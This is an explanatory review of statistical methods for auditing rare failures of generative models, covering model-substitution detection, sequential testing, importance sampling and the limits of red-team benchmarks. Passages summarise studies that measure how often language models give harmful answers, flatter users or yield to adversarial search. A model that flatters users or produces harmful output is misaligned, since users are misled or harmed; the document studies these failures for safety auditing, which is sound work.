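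A gateway passes requests on to language models from several companies, and might secretly send some to a cheaper model. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, test for this with an audit called IRIS, which asks for random numbers or strings and looks for patterns typical of a different model. IRIS avoids optional stopping by using a small pilot on known models to fix the number of queries before the audit begins. In one experiment, the team mixed real answers from 17 models so that 30% came from a substitute, and ran audits of 80 queries each. The audits detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, and raised a false alarm in 1.7% of cases with no substitution. These figures cover 218 of the 272 pairs of models and leave out 54 in which the substitute's answers too rarely looked unusual for the advertised model.

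So few queries can be enough because 30% is a very common event. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that detecting a 40% share of substituted requests took about 8 queries, and that each halving of the share doubled the number, up to 64 for a 5% share. Their formula for the favourable case is

queries = ln(1/δ) / (εq),

where δ is the accepted chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests diverted and q is the chance that the substitute's answer looks unusual for the advertised model. With δ = 5% and q = 1, this is the rule of three. A substitution in 1 of every 1,000 requests would take about 3,000 queries to detect, even if every substituted answer were recognisable.

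An image audit may also have to track several categories of failure or groups of users at once. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways to combine the bets from many streams of data into a single alarm. The standard method, a Bonferroni correction, raises the alarm when the winnings from the most successful bet reach the usual threshold multiplied by the number of streams. Multiplying all the bets together works better when many streams have a problem, but when only a few do, losses in the healthy streams can cancel out the winnings. Bharti, Pal and Sulam recommend splitting the money equally between the product of the bets and their average.

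They simulated 250 streams of results between −1 and 1 and shifted the average by 0.1 in some of them. When 75% of the streams had shifted, the product and the mixed bet typically raised the alarm within about 50 steps, sooner than the other methods. When very few had shifted, the product raised no alarm in 1,000 steps, while the mixed bet was about as fast as the standard method. A test of a medical image classifier on ten groups of images showed the same pattern. Most groups had average errors of at least 0.05, which, like the simulated shift, is far larger than a rare failure rate. For a single stream, their bound on the expected stopping time grows roughly as one over the square of the shift, so a shift of 0.001 instead of 0.1 would raise the bound more than 10,000-fold. Bets designed for rare yes-or-no events need a number of outputs proportional to 1/p rather than its square.

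Claiming that all streams are safe requires a different test from raising an alarm when any stream is bad. To claim that each of nine categories is below its limit, the auditor needs the bet against each category to reach $20. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running nine tests, because making the claim when even one category is bad would require that category's bet to reach $20, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

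### Estimates after an early stop

A test that stops early can reach a valid verdict and still give a misleading estimate of the failure rate. If an auditor stops at the first failure and reports one failure in n outputs, the estimate for a model that fails once in 1,000 outputs averages nearly 7 in 1,000, because an early failure gives a very high estimate. Wald's test can give estimates that are too low or too high. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 72% chance of passing with no observed failures, which gives an estimate of zero. If the same model is rejected after two failures, its observed rate is at least 1.1 in 1,000, about eleven times the true rate.

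The correction is simplest when the auditor tests outputs until a set number of failures, r, has occurred. If this takes n outputs, the estimate (r − 1)/(n − 1) is correct on average. Stopping at the 100th failure gives a margin of about 20% of the rate, similar to that of a fixed-size test that finds 100 failures. The number of outputs needed is unpredictable but averages 100/p, where p is the failure rate. If the auditor uses another stopping rule, they can report the confidence sequence or estimate the rate from a new sample of fixed size.

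### If the model changes during the test

Sequential tests assume that every result comes from the same model. Suppose the provider replaces the model after 2,000 clean outputs with a version that fails once in 1,000. By then the gambler has about $6, so the new version has a 30% chance of passing instead of 5%. The 2,000 outputs are evidence only about the old version, so the auditor should start again with $1. The auditor should also start again if the provider changes the filters or default settings.

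A provider may change a model without announcing it. Zhang and colleagues cite studies that found gateways silently switching or downgrading models. An auditor can repeat a few fixed prompts throughout the test and look for a shift in the results. Differences in image pixels alone are an unreliable sign of a new model, because batching can also change the pixels.

Continuous monitoring of a service needs a different test, which raises an alarm when the failure rate increases. A single bet is unsuitable because months of good results could leave it with almost no money when the problem begins. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) describes a test that starts a new bet every round and combines the bets. If the alarm threshold is 1/δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds, so a threshold of a million with one output per round gives an average of at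 least a million outputs before a false alarm. If the failure rate then rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, bets designed for that change would detect it after roughly 10,000 outputs, about ten of which would have failed.

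## Can importance sampling reduce the number of outputs?

All the tests so far draw outputs at their natural frequency, so when failures are rare, almost all the work goes into checking acceptable outputs. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 20% takes about 960,000 outputs. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test, then corrects the estimate for the higher frequency. It can cut the number of outputs by a factor of 50 or more, but only if the test reaches nearly all the places where failures occur.

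### Weighting each output

Let π(x) be the probability of input x under the prompt distribution, and let F(x) be 1 if that input produces a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the average of F:

p = Σ π(x) · F(x).

The auditor chooses a second distribution, the proposal distribution q(x), and multiplies and divides by it:

p = Σ q(x) · [π(x)/q(x)] · F(x).

The sum has the same value, but it is now an average over draws from q. The auditor draws n inputs from q and calculates

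p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(x_i) · F(x_i), with the weight w(x) = π(x)/q(x).

A failure on an input that is ten times as common in the test as in real use counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, provided that q gives some probability to every input that can fail. Its variance is

Var(p̂) = (1/n) · [Σ π(x) · w(x) · F(x) − p²].

With ordinary sampling, every weight is 1 and the variance formula becomes the binomial one, p(1 − p)/n. Only failures contribute to the sum, so the variance falls when failures have small weights. The ideal proposal distribution is q*(x) = π(x) · F(x)/p, which draws only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight then equals p, so a single draw gives the exact rate. Nobody can use this distribution, because it requires a list of all failures and the value of p, but practical methods try to approximate it.

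Most bad prompts fail on only some seeds. If the auditor reweights only the prompts, the best proposal is proportional to π(x) times the square root of the prompt's elicitation probability. It still oversamples bad prompts, though less strongly than q* would.

### A test that favours suspect prompts

Suppose a service's failure rate is 1 in 10,000 and the auditor suspects 1% of its prompts, such as those about beaches or classical paintings. The auditor draws half of the test prompts from this group and half from the rest, so a failure on a suspect prompt has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a failure on any other prompt has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

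If the suspect prompts cause all the failures, the sum in the variance formula is 0.02 × 0.0001, a fiftieth of its ordinary value, so the test needs about 50 times fewer outputs. If they cause 90% of the failures, the sum is 0.02 × 0.00009 + 1.98 × 0.00001, and the test needs only 4.6 times fewer outputs.

| Share of failures from suspect prompts | Outputs for a 20% margin | Saving compared with ordinary sampling |
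|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19,000 | 50 times fewer |
| 99% | 38,000 | 25 times fewer |
| 90% | 207,000 | 4.6 times fewer |
| 50% | 960,000 | none |
| 1% | 1,900,000 | twice as many |

In the last row, suspect prompts fail no more often than others, and the auditor would have done better with an ordinary test.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that explains the steep drop:

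Var(p̂) = (p²/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here r is the share of test outputs that fail, and D measures how far the mix of failures in the test departs from their natural mix. If suspect prompts cause all the failures, r is 0.5%, D is zero and the bracket equals 199. If they cause 90%, the first term is only 221, but the second is about 1,940. The other 10% of failures produce most of the variance because each has 99 times the weight of a failure on a suspect prompt.

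### Failures the proposal misses

An auditor who expects the 50-fold saving might test 20,000 outputs, half of them from suspect prompts. Suppose the suspect prompts cause only half of the failures. The 10,000 outputs from suspect prompts then contain about 50 failures. In 60% of such tests, the other 10,000 outputs contain no failures, and the auditor reports a rate of 5 in 100,000 with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 6.4, although the true rate is 10 in 100,000. In most of the remaining tests, one failure on an unsuspected prompt triples the estimate to about 15 in 100,000. The estimates are correct on average only because the high ones offset the more frequent low ones.

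The usual diagnostics can't detect this. A common one is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few large weights dominate. In the example, all 50 observed failures have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 50, the highest possible. Yang and colleagues point out that this number is calculated only from the failures the test found, so it can stay high when the test has missed whole groups of failures.

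Importance sampling doesn't help when a test finds no failures, unless the auditor can rule out failures on unsuspected prompts. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, an ordinary test needs about 30,000 outputs with no failures. A test that spends half its outputs on suspect prompts needs about 59,300, because the failures might all come from the other prompts, which get only half the outputs.

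The weights don't correct the judge's mistakes either, so people still have to check the flagged outputs, starting with those that have large weights.

### Learning where the failures are

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, learns the proposal distribution from the failures it finds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used it on prompts made from templates with blanks. An image auditor could do the same with a template such as "a [person] at [place] in the style of [artist]". The procedure has five steps:

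1. Start with the original distribution, in which every value of a blank is equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of prompts, generate the outputs and keep the failures.
3. Give each failure its weight, π(x)/q(x), so that values the program already favours don't count extra.
4. For each blank, calculate what share of the failures' total weight belongs to each value.
5. Move the probabilities part of the way towards these shares and return to step 2.

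Suppose the blank for the place has 20 values, so "the beach" starts at 5%. In the first batch, four of five failures (80%) are at the beach. If the program moves the beach's probability a tenth of the way toward that share, it rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%. The next batch has ten failures at the beach and one elsewhere. The beach's share of these failures is 91% before weighting and 79% after, so its probability rises to about 19%.

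These updates reduce the mismatch between q and the ideal distribution q*, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Cross-entropy is the part of that divergence that depends on q. The program treats the blanks as independent, so it can't learn that two values cause failures only in combination. It would make each value more likely separately, so some of the tested prompts would be harmless.

A learned proposal can undersample prompts that happened not to fail in the early batches. Kim and colleagues ran ten rounds, each time moving the proposal a tenth of the way toward the distribution of observed failures. A value that never appears among the failures would end with 35% of its original probability. A prompt with six such values would be about 560 times rarer than in the original distribution, so if it were sampled and failed, that single failure would have a weight of about 560.

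For this reason they drew between 10% and 50% of the final sample from the original distribution. If λ is that part's share of the sample, no weight can exceed 1/λ, and the variance can't be much more than 1/λ times that of an ordinary test of the same size. With λ at 50%, a useless proposal at worst doubles the number of outputs needed. This part of the sample also gives the auditor a chance of finding failures that the program missed.

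Learning a proposal distribution requires examples of failures, and finding the first few can take more outputs than the final estimate. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an auditor needs about 50,000 ordinary outputs to find five failures. In the best case in the table, this raises the total from 19,000 outputs to 69,000 and cuts the saving from a factor of 50 to 14. Adversarial search may find failures sooner. It doesn't measure the failure rate by itself, but the auditor can use its results to design a proposal distribution and then estimate the rate from weighted samples.

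### Arithmetic problems with blanks

Kim and colleagues tested three small language models on arithmetic: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They took nine word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and made about 100,000 versions of each by varying the names and numbers. Each model answered each question between 4 and 24 times, depending on the experiment, and its most frequent answer counted as its result.

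The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sweetened drinks, 86% of the Qwen model's failures occurred when the number for cups of water in the recipe's ratio was 1, and the model often converted cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

The team compared how many inputs ordinary sampling and importance sampling needed for a 99% confidence interval of the same width, counting the inputs used for learning. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on a problem about fruit harvests. With 16 votes per question, almost all of Gemini's failures on this problem came from multiplying 35 by 43, which occurs in one of every 540 versions of the problem. The saving was below a factor of 18 for every other pair of model and problem. The median saving was a factor of about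 4.6 when 10% of the final sample came from the original distribution and each model used its largest number of votes.

Voting increased the savings because it removed random errors and left the ones a model makes consistently. For Gemini's fruit problem, the saving was a factor of only 1.06 with four votes and 2.75 with eight. Across the 13 pairs tested with four votes, the median saving was a factor of about 1.6. Users of an image generator usually see each image without any voting, so the four-vote results are a better guide to image generators than the eight-vote results. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well without voting.

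The published savings are a best case for two other reasons. The team chose the most efficient combination of learning and test sizes after seeing the results, while an auditor has to choose in advance. They also considered only combinations whose intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repeated tests, which an auditor can't check without knowing the true rate.

Nine of the 27 model-problem pairs, four with gpt-oss-20b and five with Gemini, had no failures in about 100,000 inputs, and the team left them out of the comparison. A saving would matter most for these pairs, but they give the cross-entropy method no failures to learn from. The paper gives an upper limit of 5.3 in a million for their failure rate, based on a million draws. But those draws were bootstrapped from stored answers to the same 100,000 or so inputs, so they couldn't reveal new failures. With one fresh vote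 on each of 100,000 inputs, the same formula would give a limit of 5.3 in 100,000.

The method distinguished models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On a problem about fish, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate with 16 votes, but their estimated failure rates were 0.061% for the Qwen model, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b.

An auditor can reweight prompts even when testing a closed commercial service, because the weights depend only on the two prompt distributions, which the auditor controls. If the prompts come from usage logs, the auditor could score them all with a text classifier that takes little compute, then draw the suspicious ones more often, at a known rate.

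### Reweighting a language model's answers

Importance sampling can also estimate the elicitation probability of one fixed prompt. The proposal is then a second language model that produces harmful answers more often than the model under test. Angell and colleagues used an altered version of the original model for this, and it was this method that produced their estimates for paraphrased requests. Each harmful answer gets the weight

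w = P_original(answer) / P_altered(answer).

Both probabilities are products of the probabilities of the individual tokens, which a tester can read off if both models are available.

Because the ratios multiply, small differences compound over a long answer. If the altered model makes every token of a 200-token answer 2% less likely than the original, the weight is 57. If it makes them 5% less likely, the weight is about 28,500. A more heavily altered model produces more harmful answers but also more extreme weights. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and could also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens, so that later tokens no longer changed the weight. They chose the settings with a cross-entropy criterion on a tenth of the 313 harmful requests. Blending at each token keeps the weights finite, but it doesn't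 cap them at 1/λ, as drawing a share λ of complete answers from the original model would.

Importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request gave estimates that mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers overall, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. These counts exclude the answers used to choose the settings. The team also measured flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

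The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. One failure in 10,000 ordinary answers is compatible with a true probability from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answer among the 10,000, so a request with a very low probability of failure was included only if it produced a harmful answer by chance. They report a probability of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request, which is too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling.

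Yang and colleagues tested a related method on events whose probability they could verify. They used two small language models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, and mostly estimated how often a particular token would appear in a short text. The model's next-token probabilities give an accurate reference value for such events, even if the token never appears in the sampled texts. Their proposal is also a modified copy of the model, fitted to make the event more common but penalized for departing from the original's probabilities. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation to fit the proposal.

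The method was efficient but imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but far from the 20% margin used earlier. The method also needs a smooth score that rises as the model gets closer to the event, and if the score leaves out one way of failing, the proposal distribution will too. A token's probability is an easy score to use, but a harmful answer is harder to score because it can take many more forms.

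Both methods need an altered copy of the model and the exact probability that the original assigns to each complete answer, which outside auditors often lack.

### Reaching rare outputs in stages

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid building a second model. They studied TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, and asked how often it would produce text that is hard to read. Their method, transition path sampling, starts from a finished story, cuts it at some point and lets the model write a new ending. A rule that favours harder text decides whether to keep the new version, and the process repeats. The resulting stories follow a tilted distribution,

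p_λ(story) ∝ e^(−λ · score) · p(story),

where a negative λ favours high scores. The team increased the tilt in ten steps in each direction and combined all the samples to reconstruct the original distribution.

Dorman and colleagues used more than 400 million tokens for path sampling and about as many for 4.2 million ordinary stories. Ordinary sampling found few or no stories in the extreme ranges, while path sampling gave estimates for probability densities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could measure. Many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times. However, successive stories in a chain resemble each other, and doubling the length of the chains changed some of the extreme estimates by nearly their full value. Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are likely to have the right order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried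 the method on their own events, it never reached events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

The model's probabilities cancel out of the weights, so Dorman and colleagues argue that path sampling can work through an ordinary commercial interface. The interface would have to let the tester continue an answer from a chosen point. The tester also needs a score that changes gradually, because a yes-or-no label cannot guide the sampling until it has found a failure.

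Subset simulation, a method from engineering, uses such a score to split a rare event into several common ones. Suppose a classifier scores images for nudity. The auditor sets a first threshold that 10% of images exceed, then a second that 10% of those exceed, and so on. If the sixth threshold marks a failure, the failure rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in a million.

With 1,000 independent images at each stage, the 6,000 images would give about the same precision as 18.5 million ordinary ones. In practice, the saving is smaller because the auditor makes each stage's images by slightly changing those that passed the last stage, so they resemble each other. The estimate can also be too low if some failures come from images that score low at the early stages, because the simulation may discard those images before reaching the failures.

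Choosing a good score by hand requires knowing what failures look like. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a learned score, which measures how close a model's internal representation of an input is to known failure regions, and sets the thresholds from the data. It also gives an upper limit on the failure rate that remains valid if the test stops early. On the misclassification of handwritten digits, where ordinary sampling could supply the true rate, its average error was 400 to 500 times lower than that of traditional subset simulation with tuned settings.

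They also applied it to attacks on language models, using the internal activations of Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for unsafe content. When at least 1 in 1,000 inputs was adversarial, the estimates differed from the reference values by an average of 2.6%. The reference values had an average margin of error of about 28%, so the estimates' true error could be larger than 2.6%. The method needs access to internal activations, and the test covered attack rates that ordinary sampling can still measure.

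### The starting noise of an image generator

Image generators that start from random noise, known as diffusion models, have an advantage over language models here. The values in the starting grid follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the generator makes no further random choices, the prompt and the noise fully determine the image. An auditor who can supply the noise can draw it from a different distribution and calculate the weights from two known formulas, without knowing how probable the model considers the finished image. If the auditor shifts the noise z by a vector m, the weight is

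w(z) = exp(|m|²/2 − m · z).

As a best case, suppose a prompt fails once in a million images, and only when the noise lies more than 4.75 standard deviations along one known direction. Shifting the noise by that amount in that direction makes half of the images fail. The auditor can then estimate the original failure rate to within 20% from about 520 images, instead of roughly 94 million. Real failures are unlikely to follow such a simple boundary, and the auditor would first have to find the direction.

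The size of the noise grid makes importance sampling difficult. Older Stable Diffusion models start from 16,384 random values for a standard image. Increasing the standard deviation of every value by 1% raises the average squared weight from 1 to 24, and a 2% increase raises it to more than 200,000. A useful proposal distribution can therefore change the noise in only a few directions.

Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, analyse this kind of problem for any system with normally distributed inputs. They show that the cross-entropy criterion can lead to a proposal that is too narrow. When failure means that a single input exceeds 4, the criterion gives a proposal variance of about 0.05. In this case, any proposal with a variance below half the original gives the estimate an infinite variance, because the test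 too rarely samples failures far from the proposal's centre, and those failures have enormous weights. They avoid this by keeping every variance in the proposal above half the original, which makes the variance of the estimate finite but not necessarily small.

Lorek and colleagues also address the lack of failures at the start: their program first targets the highest-scoring part of each batch, then raises the threshold until it reaches the actual failures. An image auditor could use a classifier's score in the same way, with the same risk of missing failures that score low.

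With a proposal learned for one prompt, an auditor can estimate only that prompt's elicitation probability. To estimate an overall failure rate, the auditor would have to learn a new proposal for each prompt or find directions in the noise that cause failures across many prompts. Li and colleagues found that good and bad seeds carry over to new kinds of object, which suggests that some of these directions may exist, at least for counting errors.

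The method also works for generators that add fresh noise at every step, because the distribution of that noise is known too, but the weights multiply over the steps as they do over the tokens of a language model's answer. A hosted service may accept a seed but not a custom grid of noise, or may offer no control over the noise at all, but its auditors can still reweight the prompts.

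## What can adversarial search show about a failure rate?

Importance sampling can recover a failure rate from a test that over-represents some inputs, because the auditor knows by how much each input is over- or under-represented. Adversarial search can find failures faster, but the auditor no longer has that information. A person or program picks each input to try to cause a failure, usually after looking at earlier results. If 400 of 10,000 attempts succeed, 4% is the success rate of that search rather than the model's failure rate, and a better search of the same model might succeed 40% of the time.

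A single failure does prove something about ordinary use, provided that its prompt x can occur there. If π(x) is the prompt's probability and e(x) its elicitation probability, then

p ≥ π(x) · e(x).

Suppose a search covers 100,000 equally likely versions of "a [person] at [place] in the style of [artist]" and finds one that produces failures. The search picked this prompt because its early images failed, so counting those images would bias the estimate. The auditor instead generates 100 new images from the prompt, and 60 fail. The prompt's elicitation probability is then at least 51% with 95% confidence, so the failure rate across the template is at least 5 in a million. For prompts that users write freely, the probability π(x) of a given prompt is unknown, and a failure proves only that the rate is above zero. A failure on a string of characters that no user would type doesn't prove even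 that, though it may matter for deliberate misuse.

People still have to confirm what a search finds, because a program that looks for high classifier scores will also find the classifier's mistakes.

### Searching for missing and confused objects

Ordinary mistakes are good targets for search because they are still common. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), the leading generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, lost points mainly for drawing the wrong number of objects. A search can vary the prompt, the starting noise or both. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* varies both, looking for natural prompts that produce the wrong content and for noise that produces an unrelated image.

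In *Failure Atlas*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched only the prompts, but on a very large scale. Their program, FailureAtlas, combines 758 objects with 437 attributes such as colours, materials and backgrounds. It tests each object first alone, then with one attribute, then with two. For each combination, it generates 25 images and asks a vision-language model multiple-choice questions about the object and its attributes. If fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt, the combination counts as an "error slice".

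Testing all 7.36 million combinations would take about 184 million images, so the program takes two shortcuts. When a combination fails, it skips every longer one that contains it. For example, if "a dog" fails, it never tries "a jumping dog". It also trains a small model on the results so far to predict which combinations will fail, and tests those first, which finds failures about twice as fast.

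| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5: tested | Error slices | SDXL Turbo: tested | Error slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 758 | 162 (21%) | 758 | 91 (12%) |
| With one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72%) |
| With two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42%) |

The search of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 11 million images and found that the model had trouble drawing dusty chopsticks and sitting zebras. SDXL Turbo drew a paper aeroplane when prompted for a paper helicopter.

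These percentages don't measure how often a model fails in use. SDXL Turbo failed less often than Stable Diffusion 1.5 at every level but has more error slices, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed early and the program skipped more of that model's search tree. The share of failures also depends on when the search stops. With two attributes, the search found the first 10,000 error slices in about 12,500 combinations, or 80%, but the share over the whole level was 44%.

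Some slices are probably mistakes. A model that draws an object correctly 85% of the time will score below 80% by chance in about one in six tests of 25 images. People disagreed with the automatic judge on about 15% of attributes, which is a lot compared with the 20% of wrong answers the threshold allows. The search also can't detect rare failures. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 images has a 2.5% chance of showing at least one failure in 25, and one failure would not make it a slice. If the 11 million images had come from independent random prompts and none had failed, they would have put an upper bound of about 1 in 3.7 million on the failure rate.

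Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, start from ordinary captions instead. They generate an image for each caption and compare how strongly 32,000 visual concepts appear in the real and generated images. Four older generators tended to leave out concepts such as bird feeders and DVDs and to overuse others, such as palm trees. Nobody chose the captions to cause failures, so this method comes closer to measuring ordinary use, but it gives average differences rather than a count of failed images.

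*ORCA: Hunting Compositional Failures in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same kinds of mistake by adding a training signal that helps a generator attach attributes to the right objects. Despite its subtitle, it doesn't search for failures, so it has no count of failures found or images searched.

### The evidential ceiling

A test or search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much such a result can prove, starting with a passive benchmark (a fixed list of prompts). The examples are all language models, but the arithmetic applies to any generator.

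Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the model fails at an elevated rate p, or it fails at an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the test result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds that the rate is elevated by Λ gives the new odds. The evidential ceiling is the largest shift in the odds that one result can cause within a given budget. The result that argues most strongly for safety is a test of n prompts with no failures, for which

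Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 and r = 0.5, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would lower their probability for the elevated rate from 50% to 44%.

To reduce the odds to a fraction τ of their earlier value, the test needs about

n = −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

prompts. If N is the largest feasible number of prompts, the lowest elevated rate that a clean test can address is therefore

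p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

Kaur takes N = 100,000 and r = 0.5, and requires only that a clean result halve the odds (τ = 0.5). The boundary is then a failure rate of about 1 in 72,000. At any lower rate, Λ₀ is closer to 1, so no passive benchmark within the budget can halve the odds.

With r = 0 and τ = 0.05, the formula for n becomes the rule of three. Setting r to 0.5 doubles the number of prompts, because the elevated failure rate is harder to distinguish from half that rate than from zero. Kaur derives τ from the relative harm of the two possible wrong decisions. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, τ is 0.01. With r = 0.5 and an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000, the test then needs 9,204 prompts without a failure.

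Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the clean result is the stronger evidence when the elevated rate is above about 1 in 750. At an elevated rate of 1%, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of 14, compared with 7 for one failure. Both shifts favour the safer hypothesis, because the elevated rate would have produced about five failures. One failure favours the elevated rate only if that rate is below about 1 in 375. Whether the model can produce the failure at all is a separate question. One reproduced example shows that it can, while a clean benchmark provides little evidence either way.

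### From fixed prompts to adaptive search

To extend the argument to searches, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with two success rates. Let q₁ be the probability that the search finds a failure if the model's risk is elevated, and q₀ the probability if the risk is acceptable. After n independent searches that find nothing,

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failed search cuts the odds ninefold. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same at an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000. If q₀ is instead 85%, five failed searches together cut the odds less than one does when q₀ is 10%, and if q₀ equals q₁, a failed search doesn't change the odds. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't make a search a good test, because the search might succeed just as often against safe models.

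Each trial in the formula is a whole search. A tester who tries 100 prompts, each based on the previous answers, has completed one trial. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different tester or seed and no shared results. Kaur thinks the most likely misuse of the formula is to count each prompt as a separate trial.

### Eight benchmarks and their sizes

Kaur applied the passive formula to eight language model benchmarks. The table gives the chance that a model with the stated failure rate would pass five of them without a failure.

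| Benchmark | Prompts | Rate of 1 in 100 | Rate of 1 in 1,000 | Rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |

Seven of the eight are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and none can rule out 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models is harder. If one model fails 1% of the time and another fails half as often, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15% to 59%.

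This audit examines sample sizes and assumes the failure rates. Not all the benchmarks measure harmful output. Kaur notes that the 250 XSTest prompts are harmless requests that test for excessive refusal, and that SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. A larger benchmark also can't make up for unrepresentative prompts. For example, AdvBench and HarmBench prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries.

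### How firm is the boundary?

The boundary applies to one fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule that also counts borderline outputs raises the measured rate and can lift it above p_min, and Kaur sees this as the only way for a passive benchmark to cross the boundary. However, a stricter rule doesn't by itself tighten the bound on the original failure. Suppose an auditor counts swimwear as well as nudity and finds neither in 3,000 images. The upper bound on the nudity rate is 1 in 1,000, the same as if the auditor had looked only for nudity. To tighten it, the auditor would have to know how many swimwear images the model makes for each nude one.

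The second assumption, that trials are roughly independent, usually makes the boundary look better than it is. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts written from the same template. Kaur calculates a design effect of 1.9 for ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide about as much information as 270 independent ones.

The budget is the least certain number. Chen and colleagues generated 110 times Kaur's maximum for a single image model. With 11 million independent prompts, the boundary would fall from 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 8 million. It would also move if a method needed fewer than roughly 1/p trials. Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate with fewer trials, but it seldom strengthens the result of a test that finds no failures.

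### Types of failure not yet seen

When a test does find failures, the auditor may want to know how likely a new type is. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next output shows a new failure type ≈ types seen exactly once / outputs tested.

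Suppose 10,000 random images include 40 failures of 12 types, five of which appear only once. The overall failure rate is about 0.4%, and the estimated chance that the next image shows a new type of failure is 5 in 10,000.

To see why this works, let p_i be the probability that an output shows type i, and assume no output shows two types. The chance of seeing type i exactly once in n outputs is n · p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n − 1). Adding this up over all types and dividing by n gives

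Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^(n − 1),

which is the average chance that an output shows a type absent from the previous n − 1. The estimate needs no assumption about how many types exist or how common they are, but every output must be an independent draw from the same distribution.

If a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, which is no use as a safety claim. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) avoids this in software testing by counting kinds of program behaviour, such as the path an input takes through the code, as ecologists count species. An input that triggers the first bug would also show a new kind of behaviour, so the chance that the next input shows new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that it triggers a bug. This works less well for images, which have no equivalent of a program path. If an auditor sorted 3,000 acceptable images by type of scene and 60 types appeared only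 once, the limit would be 60/3,000, or 2%, compared with 0.1% from the rule of three.

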